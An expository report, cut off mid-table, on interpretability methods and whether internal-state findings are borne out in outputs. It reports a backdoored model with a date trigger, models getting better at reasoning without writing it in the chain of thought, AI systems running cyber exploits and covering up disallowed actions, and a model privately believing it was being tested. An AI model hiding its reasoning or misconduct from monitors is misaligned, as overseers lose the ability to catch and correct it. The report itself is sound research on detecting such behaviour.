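# Checking claims about language models' internal representations against their outputs

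## What can be measured inside a language model and at its output

Large language models are neural networks that continue text. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software then picks one of these words or fragments, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In computing the scores, the network produces many intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers that anyone with the model's weights can record and alter. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to learn what a model represents and how it reaches its answers. They might report that the numbers differ systematically between true and false statements.

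A representation-level analysis draws its conclusion from these internal numbers. An output-level check tests that conclusion against what the model produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. Output-level checks belong to the third step. Researchers disagree about how much these checks should count. Some treat internal states as evidence on their own, some accept them as evidence only where the output depends on them, and some study the model's behaviour first and then look inside.

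### From a prompt to the next token

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, follow the prompt "New Orleans is in" through a model. The text first becomes a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, the token's embedding, often several thousand numbers long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list at "in" comes to carry something about "New" and "Orleans". A small feed-forward network then transforms the list at each position separately. Both operations add their result to the existing list:

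new list = old list + attention result + feed-forward result

A hidden state, also called an activation, is the list of numbers at one token position after one layer. A model with forty layers produces 160 hidden states when it processes four tokens. Each layer adds its output to a running sum at each position, which researchers call the residual stream.

At the end, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a large table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). "Louisiana" should get a high probability here and "banana" a low one. The software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

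The next token depends only on the final hidden state at the last position. Information elsewhere in the network can affect that token only if it reaches this state, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. For example, a researcher might record the hidden states for a thousand statements, half of them true, and fit weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is higher for the true statements. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. If it predicts well, truth is decodable from those states. Probe performance is often reported as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

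*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes other researchers' work on a model that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024. The researchers computed a direction from the average difference in hidden states between "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. Scores along that direction separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest with an AUC above 0.99, although the fitting data contained neither the trigger nor the dangerous behaviour.

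High accuracy can also have simpler explanations. A probe may memorize its labels, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and report the difference in accuracy, called selectivity. A probe may also detect a correlated property instead of the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the hidden states encode which word is present, and the word largely determines its category.

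A probe leaves the model alone. Three other methods change a hidden state and then observe the output:

- Ablation removes something. With a probe direction w, the edited state is h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. A researcher might remove the direction that separates favourable from unfavourable film reviews and see whether the model can still rate reviews.
- Steering adds something. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the simplest recipe: subtract the hidden state for "Hate" from the one for "Love", and add the difference while the model writes.
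- Activation patching swaps something. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the model runs on "The Louvre is in", then on "The Colosseum is in" with some states overwritten from the first run. If the score for "Paris" rises against "Rome", those states carry information about the landmark that affects the answer.

A good test of a claim about an internal state predicts how changing that state should change the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, where the hypothesis is that one internal state holds the sum of the first two. The network is given 1, 2 and 3, but that state is replaced with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any output other than 6 or 12 would show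 only that the state affects the output in some way. In this report, a model therefore counts as using a property when changing the property's representation changes the output in the way the claim predicts.

### What counts as the output

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a statement is true, with YES or NO as the allowed answers. The full set of token probabilities is the most detailed output. The logit margin is much less detailed. It is the score for YES minus the score for NO, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The forced-choice answer is the least detailed, because it shows only which of the two scored higher. If an edit lowers the margin from 3 to 1, the odds for YES fall from about 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, but the forced-choice answer is still YES. A researcher who records only answers would see no effect.

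Probabilities and logit differences can give different results for the same experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used patching to test factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older model. It compared how strongly the effect concentrated on the last token of the subject's name, and reported a ratio of 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, state the loss of information exactly. Let Z be the correct answer, R the final hidden state, S the scores of the candidate answers and Ẑ the top-scoring candidate. The model computes S from R, and Ẑ follows from S, so

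H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the other quantity is known. Each step can raise the uncertainty and none can lower it. In their example Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the two candidates score 0 and Z − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model always answers 0 and is right half the time. Yet the margin between the two scores gives Z away completely. Its sensitivity, meaning how well it separates the two classes, is perfect (an AUC of 1), and only the threshold is wrong: with the cut-off at −1.5 instead of 0, every answer would be correct.

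Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, looked for such losses in three models that take images as well as text. They asked each model whether an object was in a picture and trained probes on successive levels of the computation behind its one-word reply, which holds a single bit. Probes on the best hidden states recovered nearly everything about the scene at close to ceiling accuracy, whether or not the question concerned it. The logits for "yes" and "no" carried mainly information that could alter the reply, such as noise in the image. Probes given more of the top logits also recovered details like the material of an object that the question had identified only by colour and shape.

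The inequality does not extend to a free-form answer, which a model writes without restriction. The network runs again for each new token, producing new hidden states, so the text can contain information that the first token's scores did not. The text also omits the scores of tokens that the software did not pick. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, *Look at the Text* (2024) found that Gemma-7b scored 30.2% by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its written answers, while a Mistral model scored about 53% either way. *My Answer is C* (2024) found first-token scores least trustworthy on sensitive questions, where a model is likely to refuse in writing but comparing its letter scores still yields a choice.

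Those were small models from 2024, but the format of the question still matters. In April 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put the same news questions to chatbots with and without answer options. Providing options raised scores by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22% for GPT-4o-mini. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one thing from each of many categories. The most common answer usually stayed the same when the one-word limit was removed. For trees, it was oak in both cases, with 94% of one-word replies and 95% of free replies, but for painters it changed from Picasso to van Gogh.

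The last thing to measure is conduct, which is what a model does over a long task with tools or other parties. Written answers don't reliably predict it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can state the turn-taking solution to a coordination game but then fail to take turns. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models' statements about themselves predict their measured behaviour. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour better, with a score of 0.35. Such statements seem to draw on general knowledge of how AI systems behave.

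### Decodable, used, known, acted on

"The model internally represents that this statement is false" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that falsity is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement is false. This depends on both the hidden states and the probe. Decodability is enough for some purposes. For example, if the concern is that stored hidden states leak a speaker's identity, it doesn't matter whether the model uses that information.

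The claim that the model uses the property is causal, so testing it requires an intervention. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example from grammar. After "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If an edit to the hidden state changes the plural to a singular, "is" should become the more probable word.

It is harder to say whether the model *knows* that the statement is false, partly because philosophers disagree about what knowledge and belief require. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that people can learn from information stored in a model even if the state that stores it isn't knowledge, much as they learn from a book. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate where the model ought to be right, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across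 subjects, and used in producing the output. One set of truth probes failed the coherence requirement. Their accuracy was over 80% on common facts but fell to between 40 and 60% once the data included negated sentences, so whatever they had found was not belief in what the sentences said. Other accounts of belief, especially in decision theory, start from an agent's choices and don't require an internal representation.

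A model's knowledge does not determine what it will do, because its actions also depend on its goals. True beliefs are useful for both informing and deceiving, so two models with the same beliefs can make opposite statements if their goals differ.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a simple grid game where the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before the model had written any reasoning, probes identified whether it had the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy on held-out positions, yet the moves it made at that point were often worse than the best available. In three cases the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way. These results are at most suggestive evidence that the model failed to act on what it knew, because the prompt stated whether it had the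 key, which made that easy to decode, and the reports came from separate runs. Three examples also don't show how often this happens.

### A model with two coordinates

A model small enough to check by hand shows the difference between information that can be decoded from a hidden state and information the model uses. Suppose the hidden state is two numbers, h₁ and h₂, each +1 or −1. The correct answer is stored in h₂, as +1 for YES and −1 for NO, and h₁ is set by a coin toss unrelated to the answer. The output depends only on h₁. The logit for YES is h₁ and the logit for NO is −h₁, so the logit margin is 2h₁.

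| Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | Correct answer | Model's answer | Answer after flipping h₂ | Answer after flipping h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | YES | YES | YES | NO |
| (+1, −1) | NO | YES | YES | NO |
| (−1, +1) | YES | NO | NO | YES |
| (−1, −1) | NO | NO | NO | YES |

A linear probe with weights (0, 1) is right in all four cases, while the model is right in two, which is chance. Ablating the probe's direction sets h₂ to zero and leaves the margin at 2h₁. Steering along that direction by any amount, or patching in h₂ from another input, also leaves the margin unchanged. Flipping h₁ reverses every answer. The correct answer can therefore be decoded from h₂, but the output depends only on h₁, which is unrelated to the correct answer. Geiger and colleagues make the same point with a slightly larger network, in which two of the three internal quantities perfectly encode parts of a sum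 but do not affect the output.

The two-logit example of Ravulapalli and Chadha also combines a perfect probe with answers at chance, but in their example the scores reflect the correct answer, which is then lost in the final choice, whereas here the scores never reflect it. The margin distinguishes the two cases, but the answers don't, because they are at chance in both.

If h₁ is a second copy of the correct answer instead of a coin toss, the model and the probe on h₂ are both always right, but editing h₂ still does not change the output. Perfect agreement between a probe and the output therefore does not show that the output depends on what the probe found.

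### Found inside or not, shown in the output or not

Finding a property both inside a model and in its output does not establish that the model represents the property and acts on that representation. The internal signal and the output may each come separately from the prompt, as with the two copies above, or the probe may be detecting a correlated property, such as word identity. Close to the output, the hidden state may already encode the coming answer, in which case the probe predicts that answer rather than anything that led to it.

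A property found inside a model but missing from its output may be hidden knowledge, if the model has learned to withhold information or mislead. It may also be a property the model doesn't use, or one that is reflected in the output scores but hidden by a badly placed threshold. The output test may have been too narrow, for example if it allowed only a one-word reply when a paragraph would have contained the property. The probe may also have computed the property itself. If a hidden state holds two numbers, a flexible enough probe can learn to output their sum, whether or not the model ever adds them.

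Sometimes a model's output shows a property that no probe finds in its hidden states. Since the output was computed from those states, the usual explanation is that the probe missed the property because it was linear and the encoding is not, it had too few examples, or it examined the wrong layer or token. Barez and colleagues therefore list "not encoded" among the conclusions that a low probe score does not support. The model may also have produced the output through a shortcut that never involves the property, or worked the property out later, in the text it wrote. In the grid game, probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before it reasoned and 13.1% afterwards, while its moves fit its apparent beliefs and preferences better after reasoning. Okcu and colleagues also found that the favoured move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Possibly the position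 was no longer needed by the end, so the last few tokens, where the probes looked, did not have to encode it.

If neither method finds the property, it may be absent, or both methods may have missed it. The probe can miss it for any of the reasons above, and the output test can miss it if no prompt drew the behaviour out. Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. For example, the model with the 2024 trigger behaves normally on a prompt dated 2023. The detector's score is also low, because it responds to the state the trigger produces and this prompt does not contain the trigger.

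## The case for reading internal states directly

Some researchers treat internal states as evidence in their own right because behavioural tests can't show that a model lacks an ability. The strongest version of their position is that a model computes more than it puts into words, so a well-supported finding about its hidden states can stand even when nothing in the output confirms it. On this view, outputs still count as evidence, but a lack of confirmation in them is only weak evidence against the finding.

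### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

The idea that models hold knowledge they don't state grew out of work on truth probes. Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to tell from hidden states whether individual statements were true, and Orgad and colleagues (2024) used a probe to pick the best of 30 answers that a model had written. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, treat such results only as hints. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting the model's uncertainty, and hidden states can indicate that an answer is doubtful without containing the right one.

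Gekhman and colleagues therefore define knowledge by ranking. Take one question, a set of correct answers in different wordings, a set of plausible wrong answers, and any method S that uses the model to score an answer. Then

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

A model with K = 1 has full knowledge of the fact according to the scoring method S. The definition works for any scoring method, so different methods can be compared on the same measure. An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

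The experiment used three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it read the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 separate questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly, so that the hidden states were likely to contain information the probe could learn.

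The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Such facts are hard to guess and usually have one right answer. Each model answered every question once by taking the most probable token at each step, and then 1,000 more times by random sampling. Another language model marked the answers against a reference. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer never came up, so the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

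The probe beat all three external scores in each of the twelve combinations of model and subject. Its average K was 40% higher than the best external score's (57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama). These percentages are relative, so if an external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% under a stricter count, which requires that no correct answer appeared in any wording, that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and that the probe ranked every pair correctly.

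One question put to Gemma was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
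| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma wrote "Volvo" in some of its samples but never "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, but none of its scores reached 0.5. The evidence of knowledge is therefore entirely in the ranking, since a researcher who used the probe as a true-or-false classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six candidates, including the right ones.

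The probe reads a state that the model computed after seeing the candidate answer, so the experiment shows that the model can recognise an answer, but not that it had retrieved the answer when it read the question. Gekhman and colleagues compare the gap to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The "True" score also benefits from seeing the candidate, and it was the best external score in every setting. Some of the knowledge that looks hidden when a model has to produce an answer is therefore available when it only has to check one, and later work found much of it already in the token scores. The probe also learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the external scores had no training. The definition requires a comparison with every possible external score, but the experiment tried only three.

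Luck could account for part of the 9%. A random score would rank the true answer first one time in 11 if there were ten distinct wrong answers, and one time in 501 if there were 500. Overall, though, the probe's rankings were clearly better than random. Choosing the sample it scored highest out of 1,000 gave the right answer to 23.7% of questions, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer and 13.3% for a sample picked at random. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, the probe's top-scoring candidate would have been right 32.0% of the time.

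The researchers tested only small models because of the cost of sampling, but a thousand attempts at a short factual question tests outputs far more thoroughly than most evaluations do. An evaluator who relied on this test would have concluded that the model didn't know the answer, and that conclusion looks wrong for about one question in fourteen.

### Reasoning that a model does not write down

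Most current models write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before an answer or action. A person or another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Because this text is part of the output, reading it is an output-level check, and it has been a strong one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this check as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and final answers alone, but warns that changes in training or increases in model size could weaken it.

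A model's written reasoning may show less of its computation as models become more capable. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. If a problem needs more steps than fit in those layers, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A more capable model can fit more steps into one pass, and the intermediate results then exist only in its hidden states.

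In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined how well models reason without writing a chain of thought and how much they can control what their chains of thought contain. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their chains of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect indicators of monitorability, but takes them together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

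Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its plans partly for this reason. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in the chain of thought. Lindsey also cites a report in which OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as describing a decline in the extent to which the chain of thought "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior".

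The Anthropic team used to aim mainly for a full, piece-by-piece account of how networks work. It now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations. Besides monitoring, Lindsey cites the need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Methods that examine internal states have already contributed to audits of production models. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed, but did not say, that it was being tested.

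An interpretability team has an interest in concluding that interpretability is needed. OpenAI's reports are stronger evidence on this point, because the company relies on reading chains of thought and was describing the decline of its own method. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising fallback, since it doesn't use other methods of looking inside the model and is only now investing more in alternatives.

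Even if output-level checks are becoming less reliable, that does not show that any particular reading of a hidden state is correct. Gekhman and colleagues could test their probe against reference answers, but no such reference exists for an unstated motive. The measurements at OpenAI and Anthropic also concern what models can do without writing, rather than how often they conceal something by not writing it. These reports are good evidence that output-level checks will miss more than they used to, which gives researchers a reason to build better internal methods.

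### The same outputs from different hidden states

Even a complete record of a network's output for every possible input would not determine its hidden states. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for a network with two linear layers, which is simple enough to analyze exactly.

The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁, which gives the hidden state h = W₁x. The second layer multiplies h by W₂, so the output is y = W₂W₁x. Now take any invertible matrix Q of the right size. Multiplying by Q and then by its inverse Q⁻¹ changes nothing, so it is possible to insert the pair between the layers:

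y = W₂W₁x = W₂(Q⁻¹Q)W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

The expression on the right describes a second network, with first-layer weights QW₁ and second-layer weights W₂Q⁻¹. Its hidden state is Qh instead of h, but its output is the same for every input.

For example, the network could add two numbers. Its first layer passes them on unchanged, so h = (x₁, x₂), and its second layer has weights (1, 1). If Q keeps the first number and adds three times that number to the second, the new hidden state is (x₁, 3x₁ + x₂). The new second-layer weights are (−2, 1), and the output is still −2x₁ + 3x₁ + x₂ = x₁ + x₂. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hidden states in the first network are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. In the second network they are (1, 3) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. A researcher who compared hidden states to see which inputs a network processes similarly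 would reach opposite conclusions about the two networks, even though their outputs are always the same.

This change preserves the properties that a linear probe can decode. Whatever a probe with weights w can read from h, a probe with weights (Q⁻¹)ᵀw can read from Qh. But a probe fitted to one network fails on the other unless it is refitted. Braun and colleagues moved a network's weights along a random walk that kept its outputs the same, and a decoder they had fitted at the start rapidly lost accuracy.

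Networks with the same outputs can also differ in what a probe can decode from them. If a network adds two numbers with a single hidden unit that holds x₁ + x₂, no probe can recover x₁ − x₂. Adding a second hidden unit that holds x₁ − x₂, with an outgoing weight of zero, lets a probe recover the difference perfectly without changing the outputs. The unused coordinate in the earlier two-number model was a unit of this kind.

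Most networks are not linear, and an arbitrary Q can't pass through a nonlinear layer, but some other changes still leave the outputs the same. In networks whose units set negative values to zero, you can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, split a unit into two copies, or add units with no outgoing weight. Braun and colleagues trained such a network, with 1,024 hidden units, to classify handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden states for 1,024 training images, displayed together, looked like a picture of two elephants. Throughout, the network gave every training image the same label as before.

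Braun and colleagues also asked why trained networks tend to have hidden states that reflect their task. Robustness to noise in the weights forces this, but good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. A network with a single hidden unit, which computes y = w₂w₁x, shows why. It copies its input whenever w₁w₂ = 1, for example with weights of 1 and 1 or with weights of 10 and 0.1. If small random errors of equal size affect both weights, the variance of the output error is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. For linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to weight noise all have the same pattern of similarities between hidden states, and that the training data completely determine this pattern. If ordinary training favours such solutions, the hidden states of real networks are much less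 free to vary than the algebra permits, though how much less is unknown for large language models.

The result is a problem for anyone who compares models by their internals. Researchers often predict one network's hidden states from another's by linear regression and take a good fit as a sign that the two process information alike. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, the fit depended mostly on which family of solutions the networks belonged to, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

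### Differences that outputs reveal too late

An evaluation covers only some inputs, and models that agree on those may disagree elsewhere. This is a reason to care how they differ inside, though it would not apply to networks that agreed on every input. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue from this that interpretability could serve as a kind of evaluation. Two models can behave identically on a benchmark, and so get the same score, while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on brittle shortcuts.

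The main example is a translation with no errors. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't specify a gender but the Spanish one needs one, so the masculine is acceptable. It may be the grammatical default, or the model may have chosen it because doctors in its training data were mostly men. A reader can't tell which from the translation alone. A researcher might find a neuron that pushes the model towards "el" and is active for this sentence. If the neuron turns out to respond to the profession, the researcher can detect the bias in a single translation, whereas outputs would reveal it only as a pattern across many.

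A neuron that is active when a sentence mentions a doctor may not be detecting doctors. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could just as well be detecting men. Only a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, or a man who isn't, can distinguish the two explanations. Lee and colleagues point to a real failure of this sort. Earlier researchers had identified a feature for refusing requests in a model's activations on chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

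For this reason, they propose counting interpretability as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, with a pass on reproducibility and a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features with only a few active at once, fail on reproducibility, partly because the features depend on the training data. Concept bottleneck models, which make their predictions through concepts chosen by experts, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights different parts of the input, fail all three.

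The requirement that claims predict outputs also limits how far this argument supports reading internals alone. A predictive claim about the translation model would specify the sentences where it will choose the wrong gender, and someone would still have to run those sentences and check the translations. Evaluators can use internal evidence first to decide what to test, which is valuable when no one has yet thought of the problem.

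Hidden differences can also surface during further training. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97 (the remainder when a sum is divided by 97). Truong saved copies of the network at different stages and continued training each copy in two ways, which were identical except that one briefly tripled weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights. After 500 steps, the difference in test loss between the two continuations was a stable property of the copy, with a reproducibility across repeats of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

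Loss and weight size did not fully predict this response. Fifteen measurements of the weights, the hidden states and the state of the training algorithm predicted part of the remaining variation within a training run. That result supports reading internal states, because it concerns future behaviour that present performance doesn't reveal. But when Truong used the same measurements to match copies from separate runs that would respond alike, they improved the matching by 16.1%, and 30% of control runs with shuffled measurements did as well or better. Measurements that are informative about one network over time may therefore not show how it compares with another. The experiment covers a single toy task, so it gives reason for caution but doesn't establish a general result.

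### The same hidden states with different outputs

Networks with identical hidden states can also produce different outputs. The earlier network that adds two numbers has hidden state (x₁, x₂) and second-layer weights (1, 1). If the second-layer weights change to (1, −1) and the first layer stays the same, the network subtracts instead. Its hidden states are unchanged for every input, so every probe result and similarity score is unchanged too, yet the outputs differ whenever x₂ is not zero. Braun and colleagues conclude more generally that a network's function can change entirely in its later layers while the representation stays the same.

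This limit applies only to hidden states taken alone. Someone with access to a language model's weights also has the layers after a given hidden state, which, together with the unembedding matrix and the hidden states at earlier positions, determine the next-token probabilities. A typical probing study reports that some property is decodable at, say, layer 20, without examining what layers 21 onwards do with it.

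Ignoring the later layers matters less when the claim is that a model has stored a fact, as in the Volvo example, because that claim allows that the fact may not reach the output. It matters a great deal when the claim is that the model will act on what it represents. In the adding and subtracting networks, a probe recovers x₂ perfectly from either hidden state, but only the second-layer weights determine whether a larger x₂ raises or lowers the output.

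## The case for requiring that the output depend on the internal state

Because identical hidden states can lead to different outputs, some researchers conclude that decoding a property is never enough to support a claim about a model's internal structure. They also require that changing the structure changes the output as the claim predicts. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measure how often such changes have the predicted effect. For example, if a feature represents references to Paris, increasing it should make the model write more about Paris. By this standard, the probe's top ranking of "Volvo Buses" showed that the right answer could be decoded from Gemma's hidden states, but not that Gemma used it.

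The argument took shape between 2019 and 2021, mostly in studies of grammar in models that are tiny by current standards.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the comparison with random labels to measure how much a probe merely memorizes. Hewitt and Liang tried it on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each distinct word received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so a probe could only memorize which word had which tag. Selectivity is again the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

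| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags. But the 1,000-unit probe did almost as well on meaningless ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

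*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels make a fair baseline. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real tags. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The baseline is questionable because each random tag depends only on the word, and hidden states usually identify the word, so they already contain most of what the probe needs.

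A control works better when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

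Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information. In the earlier two-number model, a probe on h₂ would pass any control task, even though the output does not depend on h₂.

### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe would find a property that a model had no reason to use. Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the training data contained only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it could not help with the task. They trained comparison models on the same number of ordinary pairs.

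The probes recovered tense about equally well from models trained only on the past tense and models given ordinary training. For one type of model, accuracy was 82.8% with past-tense training and 82.9% with ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. No verb in the probe's test set appeared in its training set, so the probe could not have memorized the test verbs.

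Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, probing accuracy on tense for the same type of model fell to between 61% and 64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training. They also built an artificial task with strings of a's and b's, where only the first letter mattered, and inserted a c at random into half of the strings. Probes could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. The probes did worse on models with smaller hidden states, which suggests that a model keeps information it doesn't need when its hidden state has spare capacity.

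None of these models was a transformer, the architecture of current language models. The experiment also did not test whether tense affected the models' answers. A model that has seen only the past tense might respond to the present tense arbitrarily, and finding out whether it does requires an intervention.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed one. If a model uses a property, then removing it from the hidden states should make the model's predictions worse. They tested BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides and has hidden states of 768 numbers. The procedure has five steps:

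1. Record hidden states for words with known labels, such as noun or verb, and train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the label.
2. Multiply every hidden state by P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖², where I is the identity matrix. This is the ablation described earlier, written as a matrix. Since wᵀP = wᵀ − wᵀ = 0, the classifier now gives every word the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited states. If it finds another direction that predicts the label, project that out too, and repeat until accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
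4. Run the remaining layers on the edited states and record which words the model predicts.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original states and compare the damage.

The last step is necessary because almost any large edit makes a model worse. A property with many labels needs one w per label, so each round removes several directions. With 12 parts of speech, for example, 22 rounds removed 264 directions.

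In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before the edit. The researchers edited the last layer, after which the only remaining computation is the step from hidden state to word.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
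| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
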